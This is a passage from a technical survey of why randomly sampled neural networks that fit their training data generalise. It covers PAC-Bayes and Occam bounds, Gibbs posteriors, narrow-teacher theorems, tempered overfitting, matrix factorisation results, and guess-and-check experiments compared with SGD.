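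A corollary turns this into a statement about volume. Replacing 3 ln(2/δ) with 6 ln(2/δ) raises the requirement in the example from 1,608 training examples to about 1,829. Then, for at least 95% of training sets, interpolators with a true error of 5% or more make up less than 5% of the posterior. Their share falls exponentially as examples are added, and with 4,000 the bound on it is below one in a billion. This proves the volume hypothesis for any prior that gives the teacher enough mass.

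An unrepresentative training set or an unlucky list of guesses can spoil the result. Buzaglo and colleagues treat the two separately, and the list matters much less because it only has to contain the teacher reasonably early. A list in which the teacher comes ten times later than expected is very rare, and it adds only ln 10 to the logarithm. If the learner fixes its list before receiving the data, 1,570 examples are enough for all but one list in a billion to succeed on at least 95% of training sets.

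### Accepting some errors

Often no hypothesis is perfect, or some of the labels are wrong. Buzaglo and colleagues extend their lemma to a teacher with true error ε*. The learner now stops at the first hypothesis with a training error of at most ε* + ε, and its true error is at most ε* + 2ε, with probability 1 − δ, if

N ≥ [−ln p̃ + 3 ln(2/δ)] / (2ε²)

Keeping the true error within 5 percentage points of the teacher's requires ε = 0.025. With the same p̃ and δ as before, this takes about 64,300 examples, forty times as many as with a perfect teacher. Halving the permitted excess error quadruples the number of examples needed, whereas with a perfect teacher, halving the permitted error only doubles it.

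The difference arises because a single mistake no longer rules out a hypothesis. The learner has to tell one error rate from another, and both measured rates vary from sample to sample. The proof bounds this variation with **Hoeffding's inequality**: the training error of a fixed hypothesis is below its true error by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). Because this bound holds for every true error rate, it has to be loose enough to cover a rate of 50%, where the variation is largest.

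A tighter inequality takes the actual rates into account. It uses the **relative entropy** between two error rates a and b,

kl(a, b) = a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

which is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. The probability that a hypothesis with true error b has a training error of a or less, for a below b, is at most exp(−N × kl(a, b)). When a is zero, this is exactly (1 − b)^N, the expression for a hypothesis that makes no mistakes.

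The relative entropy inequality can give a much tighter guarantee than Hoeffding's. Suppose a learner accepts a hypothesis with 5% training error on its millionth try, with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 as before. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a true error of at most 17%, while the relative entropy inequality guarantees at most about 12%. If the teacher is wrong 5% of the time, using the relative entropy in the lemma lowers the requirement from 64,300 examples to about 21,000. Buzaglo and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on 1/ε² can be improved, but at the small error rate in this example, much of the sample requirement comes from their choice of inequality.

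Hoeffding's inequality also gives a version of the Occam bound for hypotheses that make some training errors. Wilson uses it to argue that existing theory already accounts for large networks. The bound is

true error ≤ training error + √([ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / (2N))

and one way to choose P is by file size, giving more weight to networks that compress into fewer bits. A network that fits into 10,000 bits and was trained on a million examples then has a true error at most 5.9 points above its training error. Unlike the certificate, this bound applies to networks trained with SGD. It holds for all hypotheses at once, so the training data may influence which one the learner picks, provided that the weights P(h) were fixed beforehand. Wilson stresses that P doesn't have to be correct, or to have played any part in training, and that a poor choice only makes the bound loose.

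### PAC-Bayes bounds

The general theory of such guarantees is called **PAC-Bayes** (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The bounds in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) hold for any prior over any set of hypotheses, and they depend on the distance between the prior and the posterior instead of the size of the set. If the data barely change the learner's distribution over hypotheses, the learner has had little opportunity to overfit.

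Theorists measure this distance by the relative entropy from prior to posterior. For each hypothesis they take the logarithm of the ratio of its posterior to its prior probability, and then they average over the posterior. Call the result D. A standard form of the theorem, given in Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, says that with probability at least 1 − δ over training sets, every posterior satisfies

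kl(mean training error, mean true error) ≤ [D + ln(2√N/δ)] / N

In generate-and-check, the posterior probability of an accepted hypothesis is its prior probability divided by the acceptance probability p. The ratio of posterior to prior is therefore 1/p for every accepted hypothesis, and D is −ln p. In the number example, p is 4/11 and D is 1.01. Applying the theorem therefore requires only the acceptance probability, without a teacher. The search takes about 1/p tries, so ln T is close to −ln p and the theorem agrees with the certificate.

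If there is a teacher, it belongs to the accepted set, so p is at least p̃ and D is at most −ln p̃. Buzaglo and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round, but their conclusion follows from the correct version. When many other hypotheses also fit the data, the guarantee can be much better than −ln p̃ implies.

### The average draw and a single draw

The PAC-Bayes theorem above limits the mean true error over the posterior. This is the error rate of a learner that draws a new hypothesis for every input it labels. Generate-and-check draws one hypothesis and keeps it, and that hypothesis could be much worse than the average. If the mean true error is 5%, up to a tenth of the draws could be wrong on half of all inputs. Bastian and colleagues give medical diagnosis as a case where a guarantee for the average isn't enough, because a patient needs one reproducible answer.

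A guarantee for single draws follows from the one for the average, but this route takes many more examples. To ensure that at most 5% of draws have a true error above 5%, the mean true error has to be below 0.25%. In the example with p̃ = 2^−100, this takes about 31,000 examples, whereas the corollary about volume needs only 1,829.

A second family of theorems, called disintegrated, applies to single draws. The version that Bastian and colleagues quote replaces D with the logarithm of the ratio for the hypothesis drawn. It holds with probability 1 − δ over both the training set and the draw, for a posterior produced by an algorithm specified in advance. For most posteriors the ratio varies from draw to draw, so the guarantee depends on which hypothesis is drawn. Under generate-and-check, the ratio is 1/p for every accepted hypothesis, so the limit for a single draw is the same as the limit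 for the average.

Buzaglo and colleagues find that a general theorem of this kind gives a much looser bound than their lemma. The form in Bastian and colleagues gives a tighter bound. With p = 2^−100 and 1,608 examples, it limits the true error of a single draw to 4.8%, slightly below the lemma's 5%.

### Random labels

A guarantee that holds for every prior also holds for a network that can memorise noise. This is possible because p is usually very small when the labels are coin tosses. Any fixed hypothesis matches N random labels with probability 2^−N, so the mean of p over all labellings is also 2^−N, whatever the prior. A few labellings may have a much larger p, but by Markov's inequality the chance that p exceeds a thousand times 2^−N is at most one in a thousand.

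The main term of the bound, −ln p divided by N, is therefore at least about ln 2, or 0.69. A 69% limit on the true error is uninformative, because tossing a coin achieves 50%. The bound should be uninformative here, since nothing can predict random labels better than a coin toss. The architecture and prior are the same as for real labels, so the bounds for a network that has learned something and one that has memorised differ only because the acceptance probability differs.

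A tiny p makes the guarantee uninformative, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is bad. If the teacher has a prior mass of 2^−N and is the only hypothesis that fits, the search returns a perfect hypothesis after about 2^N tries, yet the bound is as uninformative as it is when the labels are noise.

### Gibbs and Langevin sampling

The Gibbs posterior, which penalises training errors gradually, has guarantees of the same kind. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, proves one for single draws. Let v(r) be the prior mass of all hypotheses whose training error is at most r above that of the hypothesis drawn. In place of −ln p, the bound has

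β × r + ln(1/v(r))

and it holds for whichever r makes this smallest. If r is large enough to include every hypothesis, the second term vanishes and β is left. A learner with β far below N therefore has a true error close to its training error on any data, but only because it hardly fits the data at all. If r is zero, the first term vanishes, and the bound depends on the mass of hypotheses that fit at least as well. As β grows without limit, the expression approaches −ln p, where p is now the prior mass of the hypotheses with the lowest training error.

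Maurer calls it "at first puzzling" that the guarantee for one hypothesis improves when other hypotheses also fit the data. The finite-class bound makes this less strange. If k of K equally likely candidates fit, p is k/K, so the ln K in the original bound becomes ln K − ln k. This term shrinks as k grows because the learner needs less luck to find a candidate that fits when more of them do.

The bound also bears on a dispute about whether flat regions of the loss explain generalisation. Researchers have often found that networks in flat regions generalise well. Critics argue that flatness can't be the explanation, because a change of coordinates can make a flat region narrow without changing what any network computes. This objection doesn't apply to prior mass, because a change of coordinates transforms the prior along with the region and leaves the region's mass unchanged.

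Maurer considers handwritten digits, where 10,000 examples are enough for a test error of about 1%. For the bound to explain this, hypotheses with a training error below 0.1% would need a prior mass of about e^−100, or 4 × 10^−44. That is a small mass to require, but nobody could check it by drawing random networks, and Maurer concedes that the bound "seems incomputable".

Maurer and colleagues found a way to estimate the missing quantity from the area under the curve of mean training error against β, which equals −ln Z. If the drawn hypothesis has no training errors and A is the area up to the chosen β, then with probability at least 1 − δ

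true error ≤ 2 × [A + ln(2√N/δ)] / N

One can therefore estimate a prior mass far too small to sample by measuring training errors at a series of values of β. At high β, a large network has a training error near zero on both real and random labels. At low β, its error is higher on random labels, because they are harder to fit when errors carry only a small penalty. A network that will generalise well at high β already has a lower training error at low β.

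Maurer and colleagues tested this on two-class versions of standard image collections, such as the digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, with 2,000 to 8,000 examples. The networks had about 400,000 weights or more. They used Langevin methods to sample approximately from the Gibbs posterior. On the digits, the mean training error fell from 50% at β = 0 to 17% at β = 500 and 10% at β = 1,000. It fell more slowly on pictures of animals and vehicles, which were harder to classify and on which the networks also overfitted more.

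The rigorous version of the bound includes extra terms for the error that Langevin sampling introduces. Even under favourable assumptions, keeping these terms small would require steps of about 10^−7, which is impractical. Maurer and colleagues therefore calibrate the bound. They train the same network on random labels, where the true error is 50%, and find the factor by which to multiply the area so that the bound equals 50%. They then multiply the area for the real labels by this factor, which is 0.77 for the digits and 0.89 for the other pictures. This assumes that the sampler distorts both areas in the same proportion. They justify that assumption only for a simple linear model in the limit of large β.

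The calibrated limits stayed above the test error in every case tested, and were often close to it. The gap was much wider on the full ten-class digit task, where a convolutional network with a test error of 1.8% had a limit of 20%, and a fully connected one with 3.4% had a limit of 25%. The best limits from an earlier method, which trains networks to make the limit small, were 22% and 32%. So the area under the curve distinguishes real labels from random ones and ranks tasks sensibly, but it accounts for only part of the networks' accuracy on the ten-class task.

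The certificate can't cover a learner that moves step by step, but there is also a guarantee for learners that use Langevin methods. If the sampler starts from the prior and the Gibbs posterior is its long-run distribution, the relative entropy between its current distribution and that posterior never increases. Maurer and colleagues use this to bound D throughout training. The bound starts at β times the mean training loss under the prior and moves towards the area A as the sampler converges. The requirement for single draws is much stronger, because the sampler has to come exponentially close to the Gibbs posterior as N grows. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the results may carry over to SGD, which resembles Langevin sampling without the noise, but they have only preliminary experiments to support this.

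### If the prior is right

None of these guarantees requires the prior to describe the world correctly. *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) proves that if the prior is correct, meaning that the teacher is itself a random draw from it, then one draw from the posterior makes mistakes at most twice as often as the best possible method.

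The proof looks at one new input. Let q be the posterior weight of the hypotheses that label it "yes". Since the teacher came from the prior, its distribution given the training data is the posterior, so the correct label is "yes" with probability q. The best prediction is the label with more weight behind it, which is wrong with probability min(q, 1 − q). A single draw says "yes" with probability q, independently of the teacher. It is wrong when the two disagree, which happens with probability

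2q(1 − q) ≤ 2 × min(q, 1 − q)

Averaging over inputs and training sets preserves the factor of two.

In the number example, if the four rules left after the labels on 3 and 7 are equally likely to be true, the best prediction is wrong 10% of the time and a single draw 12.5%. The two methods do equally well on the number 5, where the rules are evenly split. A single draw's error gets close to twice that of the best prediction only on inputs where rules with nearly all the posterior probability give the same label. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, gives the figures for a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary through the origin in d dimensions. With a uniform prior and m examples, where m is much larger than d, the best prediction has an error of about 0.44d/m and a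 single draw about 0.62d/m, a ratio of √2.

With a correct prior, the error of a single draw is also at most 2d/m, where d is now the **VC dimension**, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. This bound doesn't help with networks that can fit random labels to the whole training set, because d is then at least m.

The factor of two holds on average over teachers, but it can fail for a particular one. If three quarters of the posterior weight is right on each input, a majority vote is never wrong, but a single draw is wrong a quarter of the time. A similar inequality in the other direction holds for any teacher and any prior. As Bastian and colleagues note, a majority vote is wrong at most twice as often as a single draw is on average, because the vote is wrong only when at least half of the weight is wrong.

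### Counting mistakes

The prior doesn't have to be right for a guarantee about the total number of mistakes. Suppose that the examples arrive one at a time, and that the learner predicts each label before seeing it, using a hypothesis drawn from the current posterior. A win-stay, lose-sample learner does this. If an example reduces the acceptance probability from p to p′, the share of the posterior that it refutes is 1 − p′/p, which is also the learner's chance of a mistake. Haussler and colleagues use the inequality 1 − x ≤ −ln x, which here gives

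chance of a mistake ≤ ln p − ln p′

Adding these terms over a sequence of examples cancels the intermediate values. The expected number of mistakes is at most −ln p for the final p, and so never more than −ln p̃. With a teacher of prior mass 2^−100, the learner makes at most about 69 mistakes on average, even if the sequence never ends.

If the prior is correct, the limit is tighter, and the expected number of mistakes is at most half the average of log₂(1/p) over teachers drawn from the prior. In the number example, this limit is 0.79 mistakes for the labels on 3 and 7, and the exact expected number is 0.76.

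The limit of 69 mistakes holds for any sequence of inputs fixed in advance, even if the examples depend on each other or come from different sources. But it doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen, so a learner could label 10,000 similar inputs correctly and then make most of the 69 mistakes as soon as the inputs change.

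## What has been proved about networks with random weights

The number of examples that a generate-and-check learner needs depends on the teacher's prior mass, which the general guarantees do not specify. With neural networks, this mass is set only indirectly, because the learner draws each weight at random and the architecture turns the weights into a function. If every function were equally likely, the learner would learn nothing about new inputs, because half the functions that fit the training set would label a new input "yes" and half "no". Random weights can avoid this by giving some functions far more mass than others, and several proofs establish which functions get more and how much more.

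### Descriptions that end early

Buzaglo and colleagues explain the main mechanism with an example that doesn't involve neural networks. Suppose each hypothesis is a program written in bits that ends with the marker "END", which appears nowhere else in it. The learner draws a string of C random bits and ignores everything after the first "END". If a program is k bits long, including the marker, then every string that starts with those k bits encodes it, whatever the other C − k bits are. Its prior mass is therefore at least 2^−k. Drawing strings uniformly thus makes short programs much more likely than long ones.

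With strings of C = 1,000 bits and a teacher of 100 bits, 2^900 strings encode the teacher, which gives it a prior mass of 2^−100. About 1,608 examples are then enough for a true error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, as in the earlier example with the same mass. Lengthening the strings to a million bits doesn't change this number.

Picking the most likely string that fits the data doesn't work, because every string has the same probability, 2^−1,000. The Occam bound for a learner that does this requires about 13,900 examples, or 13.9 million if the strings have a million bits. The method would work if the learner first added up the probabilities of all the strings that encode the same program. Generate-and-check doesn't need this step, because a program with many encodings is generated more often.

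The advantage of short programs also disappears if the code has no redundancy. Suppose the learner draws uniformly from a list of all valid programs of at most 1,000 bits, each listed once. Nearly all of them are close to the maximum length, and the 100-bit teacher is no more likely than any other program. The programs are the same as before and the prior is still uniform, but the number of examples needed now depends on the longest program allowed instead of on the teacher. Some of the advantage may remain if several programs compute the same function. Even with a redundant code, the learner favours functions that are short in that code, so the objection that Sterkenburg and colleagues raise about description length applies here too.

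### A small network inside a large one

In a neural network, neurons that have no effect on the output correspond to the ignored bits. Buzaglo and colleagues consider a narrow teacher and a wider student with the same number of layers. Layer l has d*_l neurons in the teacher and d_l in the student. Each weight takes one of Q equally likely values, including zero.

A student computes the same function as the teacher if some of its neurons copy the teacher's and ignore all the others. The copying neurons need the teacher's weights, and the weights that connect them to surplus neurons in the layer before must be zero. The surplus neurons' own incoming weights can take any value. Counting one offset (a constant added to the neuron's input) per copying neuron, the number of weights that need a particular value is

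plain count = sum over layers of (d*_l × d_(l−1) + d*_l)

Each of these weights has the right value with probability 1/Q, so −ln p̃ is at most the count times ln Q.

A small change to the architecture creates more redundancy. In a scaled network, each neuron multiplies its weighted input by an extra number of its own. If this number and the offset are both zero, the neuron outputs zero (provided that the activation function is zero at zero), and all its incoming and outgoing weights are free. The count becomes

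scaled count = sum over layers of (d*_l × d*_(l−1) + 2d_l)

Common techniques such as batch normalisation add scaling factors of this kind to real networks.

For example, suppose there are 20 inputs, a student with layers of 100, 100 and 1 neurons, a teacher with layers of 5, 5 and 1, and four possible values for each weight. The plain count is 105 + 505 + 101 = 711, and the scaled count is 300 + 225 + 7 = 532. Each fixed weight adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to −ln p̃. The table gives the number of examples needed for a true error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, and compares these two cases with bounds that count every network in a class:

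| What the bound counts | Weights | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Every plain student network | 12,301 | 341,000 |
| Weights fixed by the teacher, plain student | 711 | 19,900 |
| Weights fixed by the teacher, scaled student | 532 | 15,000 |
| Every network as narrow as the teacher | 141 | 4,000 |

A learner that knew the teacher's size could search only networks of that size and would need only 4,000 examples. Random sampling from the large network doesn't use this information, but its requirement of 19,900 examples is much closer to 4,000 than to 341,000. The true requirement is about 900 examples lower, because any of the student's neurons can copy the teacher's, and there are about 9 billion ways to choose and order five neurons out of 100 in each hidden layer. Guessing remains infeasible, since 4^−711 is about 10^−428.

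The requirement grows with the student's width, but more slowly than the number of weights does. With 200 neurons in each hidden layer, the student has 3.6 times as many weights, while the plain count rises to 1,311 and the scaled count to 932. Scaling helps more when the teacher is wider, because the plain count multiplies the teacher's width by the student's. In the original student, a teacher with layers of 20, 20 and 1 neurons has a plain count of 2,541 and a scaled count of 1,222.

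Buzaglo and colleagues prove similar bounds for convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, with channels in place of neurons. Berchenko obtained related results for random trees that compute yes-or-no functions, using a "naive algorithm" that Pakman and colleagues identify as generate-and-check.

### Does a narrow teacher exist?

The theorem is useful only if some narrow network labels every example correctly. In the worked case, the teacher feeds 20 inputs into five neurons, so its label depends only on five weighted sums of those inputs. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that this restriction matters less for convolutional networks, where a colour picture has only three input channels, and that many real datasets vary in fewer directions than they have inputs.

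They can't check directly whether such teachers exist for real tasks, so they calculate how narrow a perfect teacher would have to be for the bound to equal a real network's test error. The calculation assumes weights with four possible values and a training set the size of ImageNet (about 1.28 million labelled photographs). For ResNet18, a standard image classifier with a test error of about 30%, the teacher would have an eighth of the channels in each layer and about 241,000 weights. For the larger ResNet50, with an error of 25%, it would have a twentieth of the channels and about 159,000 weights.

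Buzaglo and colleagues conclude that their bound allows a teacher of non-trivial size, which seems optimistic. A network of 241,000 two-bit weights fits into about 60 kilobytes, and it would have to label every photograph correctly, which no network of any size has done. The theorem also covers only two classes, whereas ImageNet has 1,000. Failing to train such a small network wouldn't prove that it doesn't exist, because small networks are much harder to train than large ones. A teacher that makes some mistakes is more plausible, but the number of examples then grows with the square of 1/ε.

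### Weights that can take any value

Ordinary weights are real numbers, and a randomly drawn real number has zero probability of being exactly zero. The student can therefore only approximate the teacher, and a proof has to show that the approximation is good enough.

Buzaglo and colleagues do this for two-layer networks without offsets. They assume that every training input is at an angle of at least α from the boundary where each of the teacher's hidden neurons switches on or off, with a similar margin for the output. A student neuron whose weights point within α of the teacher neuron's then switches on and off for the same training inputs. Each of the teacher's first-layer weights adds ln(1/sin α) to the bound instead of ln Q, so a margin of 0.01 radians adds about as much as allowing each weight 100 possible values. For normally distributed inputs, they found margins close to the limit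 of numerical precision, and the result was no better than for quantised weights.

Madhow and Wang use a construction they call a deep lift to extend the argument to networks of any depth that use ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs. The copying neurons have weights within a small distance of the teacher's. The surplus neurons receive very small weights from the copying neurons and have strongly negative offsets, so they always output zero. All weights leaving a surplus neuron are free, including those between surplus neurons, which make up most of the weights in a wide network. This set of weight settings has positive volume, unlike the set of exact copies.

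For a teacher of width w and depth d inside a student of width W and depth D, the true error after N examples is at most about

w × d × W × D / N

up to constants and logarithms. An error here means that the output misses the correct value by more than a chosen tolerance. The factor d appears because small deviations in the weights can grow exponentially as they pass through the teacher's layers. Madhow and Wang show that this factor can be much smaller for teachers that damp such deviations.

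The hidden factors are large. In the worked case, with inputs and weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, each weight adds as much as 51 to the bound, compared with 1.39 when it had four possible values. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1, guaranteeing an error of 5% would take about a million examples, more than the bound that counts every four-valued network requires. The theorem's requirement grows more slowly, however. For a fixed teacher, it rises in proportion to the student's width, while the counting bound rises with the number of weights, and so with the square of the width.

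The teacher only has to approximate the target function, so Madhow and Wang also give guarantees for smooth functions that no small network computes exactly. For a function of p inputs with β bounded derivatives, the average error falls at least as fast as N^(−β/(β + 2p)), again up to logarithms. With 20 inputs and two derivatives, the exponent is −1/21, so halving the guaranteed error takes about two million times as many examples. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't explain good generalisation in high dimensions, and the useful guarantees are still those for functions with a small teacher.

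### Exact fits to real-valued labels

A real-number label gives the learner much more information than a yes or no. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) prove in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* that a model chosen at random from those that fit such labels exactly can have zero generalisation error after a finite number of examples.

The proof counts dimensions. The plain student in the worked case has 12,301 weights, and 711 of them need particular values for it to copy the teacher. The weight settings that compute the right function form a set of at least 12,301 − 711 = 11,590 dimensions. Each training example is one equation that the weights must satisfy, and it removes one dimension from the set of wrong fits. After 712 examples, the wrong fits have fewer dimensions than the right ones and so fill none of the volume, just as a line fills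 none of the area of a square. A random exact fit is then right with probability one. These 712 examples are far fewer than the 19,900 that guarantee a 5% error with yes-or-no labels.

The theorem requires labels without noise and smooth activation functions such as tanh, which excludes ReLU. It also requires an exact fit, which guessing never achieves. Yoshida and colleagues prove that weight settings very close to an exact fit also have a small error, but a learner that accepts any training loss below a threshold may also accept settings far from any exact fit.

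They tested the prediction by running generate-and-check on small linear networks, collecting 1,000 fits for each training set size. Test losses were low once the number of examples passed the predicted value. This is weak evidence for a helpful prior, because m + 1 points in general position determine a linear function of m inputs, so every linear function that fits them exactly is correct. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, guessing took too long, so they used Adam, a gradient method, to find most of the fits.

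### When some labels are wrong

Real training sets contain mistakes, and an interpolator has to reproduce them. A narrow teacher can't, so it no longer belongs to the accepted set and its prior mass no longer gives a bound. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves that overfitting is **tempered** for one kind of deep network. Tempered overfitting lies between benign overfitting, where memorising the mistakes does no harm in the end, and catastrophic overfitting, where the learner ends up no better than chance.

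Their networks take bits as inputs, and each neuron outputs zero or one. Every weight is also zero or one, though each neuron has a scale of −1, 0 or 1 and a whole-number offset. A teacher labels the examples, and then a share ε* of the labels flips. With enough examples, the expected true error of a random interpolator approaches 2ε*(1 − ε*) if the flips are independent of the inputs. If the flips can depend on the inputs, its limit is at most

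1 − 2^(−H(ε*))

where H(ε*) is the **binary entropy**, the average number of bits per example needed to record which labels flipped. The table measures errors against new labels that contain mistakes at the same rate:

| Wrong labels | Best possible error | Random interpolator, independent mistakes | Upper limit, any mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 28% |
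| 20% | 20% | 32% | 39% |

If mistakes are independent, a network that has memorised 10% wrong labels differs from the teacher on about 10% of new inputs. New labels are also wrong 10% of the time, so the network's output and the label differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 18% of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has nearly the same error in the limit.

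Harel and colleagues prove this with information theory, but a simpler calculation shows the idea. Take a fixed hypothesis that contradicts the teacher on a share q of inputs. To fit the training set, it has to contradict the teacher on exactly those examples whose labels flipped. With N examples, this has a probability of about

q^(ε*N) × (1 − q)^((1 − ε*)N)

which is highest when q equals ε*. With 1,000 examples and 10% mistakes, a hypothesis with q = 20% is about 2^53 times less likely to pass than one with q = 10%. A hypothesis with q = 5% is also less likely to pass, by a factor of about 2^30, because it contradicts the teacher too rarely to match all the mistakes. This is why the overfitting isn't benign.

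Such ratios determine the outcome only if the accepted set has enough probability mass, and most of the proof shows that it does. Harel and colleagues build a network that computes the teacher's label, separately looks up whether that label was flipped, and combines the two answers. Recording the flips takes about N × H(ε*) bits, and their main technical result is that a network can store them in little more than N × H(ε*) one-bit weights. Surplus neurons have no effect when their scale is zero, as in the narrow-teacher theorem. The acceptance probability is therefore at least about 2^(−N × H(ε*)). The construction is used only to prove this lower bound, so the random interpolator doesn't have to resemble it.

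The result depends heavily on one-bit weights. If each weight has four possible values, the same construction takes twice as many bits, and when 10% of the training labels are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 28% to 48%, close to the 50% of random guessing. The student must also have at least 16 layers, each wider than the teacher's by more than N^(3/4) neurons, where N is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, this means more than 1,000 extra neurons per layer. The theorem's remaining error term is proportional to the number of student neurons divided by N, so the bound is informative only for very large training sets.

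Madhow and Wang bound the error of deep ReLU networks with real-valued weights when some training labels are wrong, even if an adversary chooses which ones. Their proof adds a component to the teacher that produces a narrow spike at each wrongly labelled point. The error is then at most roughly the student's width times the share of wrong labels. For a student of width 100, this bound is uninformative once one label in 100 is wrong. Their networks are much closer to those used in practice than Harel and colleagues' are, but the guarantee is much weaker.

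### A problem where width hurts

Alexander and colleagues prove that generate-and-check fails on another problem as the network gets wider. The learner has to reconstruct a matrix (a table of numbers) from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. The true matrix has low **rank**. If the rank is one, each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. A 5 × 5 matrix of this kind has 25 entries, but nine numbers are enough to describe it. Fifteen measurements can then identify it, but only if the learner favours low rank, because infinitely many other matrices fit the same measurements.

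The learner represents the matrix as a product of d random weight matrices whose inner dimensions are all k. This **matrix factorisation** behaves like a neural network of depth d and width k, with no activation function in its basic version. The width is large enough for the product to have any rank. Alexander and colleagues measure generalisation on measurements that are orthogonal to all the training measurements, so the training data help only if the entries of the matrix depend on one another.

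With random weights, this dependence weakens as the width k grows. In a product of two matrices, each entry is a sum of k random terms. When k = 1, the matrix has rank one, and three corners of any rectangle in it determine the fourth. As k grows, each sum approaches a normal distribution and the entries become independent. If independent normal entries have equal variance, the results of orthogonal measurements are also independent, so passing the check gives no information about the rest of the matrix.

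The theorem concerns a fixed threshold for the training loss and a fixed target for the generalisation loss. As the width k grows, the chance that an accepted matrix meets the target approaches the chance for a matrix drawn without checking it against the training data. If the weights have a normal distribution, the gap is at most proportional to 1/√k. The theorem covers any fixed depth, and activation functions for which changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output, such as tanh.

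Gradient descent doesn't have this problem. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved that, in a two-layer network with no activation function, gradient descent from very small random starting weights closely recovers the matrix, with a probability that approaches one as the width grows. They assume the restricted isometry property, which means that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Alexander and colleagues combine the two results into what they believe is the first proof that generate-and-check can do worse than gradient descent.

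This doesn't contradict the narrow-teacher theorem, which requires more examples for a wider student. With 20,000 examples, the plain guarantee in the worked case is worse than a coin toss once the hidden layers have more than about 1,180 neurons. The matrix result shows that such a failure can be real, not just a weakness of the bound. The priors also differ, because when each weight has four possible values, a quarter of all weights are exactly zero, and random draws disconnect neurons far more often than with normally distributed weights.

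### Depth and low rank

Depth has the opposite effect in matrix factorisation. Multiplying by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound over many multiplications until one direction dominates and the product is close to rank one.

Alexander and colleagues use this to prove that generate-and-check succeeds in deep factorisations without an activation function. They assume that the true matrix has rank one and size one, that the measurements have the restricted isometry property for matrices of rank two, and that the learner rescales every product to size one. Then, with probability 1 − O(1/d), an accepted matrix has a generalisation loss below a constant times the training threshold. The difference between two matrices of rank one has rank at most two, so the measurements roughly preserve its size. An accepted matrix that is nearly rank one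 and has nearly the same measurements as the true matrix must therefore be close to it everywhere.

Buzaglo and colleagues saw something similar in a small experiment on sparse regression, where only one input mattered. For each input, they multiplied together a chain of random weights, one from each layer. Two or three layers did little better than one, but more layers helped significantly.

In both cases, the prior favours the kind of answer that happens to be correct. A very deep factorisation puts almost all its probability near rank-one matrices, so if the true matrix had a higher rank, a strict check would reject nearly every draw. The depth theorem therefore fits the view of Pakman and colleagues that the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias.

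### Experiments on 5 × 5 matrices

Alexander and colleagues tested both predictions on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 random measurements. They ran eight trials for each setting, using no activation function, tanh or leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. In each trial they drew a fixed number of weight settings and averaged the generalisation loss over those that passed.

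The width experiments used two layers, a threshold of 0.02 and 100 million draws per trial. As the width increased, the accepted matrices got worse until they were no better than unchecked draws. Gradient descent generalised well at every width, though less well with leaky ReLU. The depth experiments used a width of five, two to ten layers, a threshold of 0.0035 and a billion draws. Generate-and-check improved with depth and approached the performance of gradient descent.

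Both trends also appeared with uniformly distributed weights, with measurements that each revealed a single entry, and with rank-two matrices and 22 measurements. The improvement with depth didn't depend on rescaling the product. Testing ordinary ReLU was impractical because it sets so many entries to zero that hardly any draw passes the check.

The threshold in the width experiments is loose. A matrix of zeros has an average training loss of 0.04 in this set-up, so a learner only has to halve that loss to pass. The depth experiments used a threshold almost six times stricter, so the two sets of results can't show how width and depth compare under the same check.

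Alexander and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of the width theorem. It fixes the threshold before the width grows, so generate-and-check might still generalise well at every width with a threshold small enough for that width. They remove this restriction only for two layers with no activation function, normally distributed weights and a true matrix of zeros. Both theorems also contain unspecified constants, so they give no guarantee for a network of a particular size. The constant in the depth theorem depends on the width, and a wider factorisation may need more layers.

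Yoshida and colleagues count dimensions, which partly answers what happens when the threshold is small. A two-layer factorisation of a 5 × 5 matrix has 10k weights. The weight settings that fit 15 measurements exactly form a set of 10k − 15 dimensions, while those that produce the true matrix form a set of only 10k − 25 dimensions if k is large. Even a learner with a threshold of zero would therefore almost never return the true matrix, although this doesn't show how large its error would be.

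## Experiments that guess weights until a small training set is fitted

The theorems cover networks with narrow teachers, very large training sets or no activation function, so they don't show how accurate randomly guessed networks that fit the training data are on a real task. If the task is small enough, researchers can measure this by running the algorithm. They collect hundreds of random networks that label every training image correctly and compare their accuracy on test images with that of networks trained by SGD.

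### The first comparison with SGD

Chiang and colleagues ran this experiment with a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, that had more than 10,000 weights. Each task used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. The networks found by guessing roughly matched SGD's accuracy on test images and did much better than linear models. They concluded that in this setting, the volume of good solutions is enough to explain why networks generalise.

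This conclusion depends on how they made the comparison. They compared guessed networks only with SGD networks that had a similar training loss, and the loss still varies among networks that make no training errors. In a two-class task, let g be the network's score for the correct class minus its score for the other class. The network is right whenever g is above zero, but the usual loss for one image is

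loss = ln(1 + exp(−g))

which keeps falling as g grows. A network that gets every image right by a wide margin therefore has a lower loss than one that only just gets them right.

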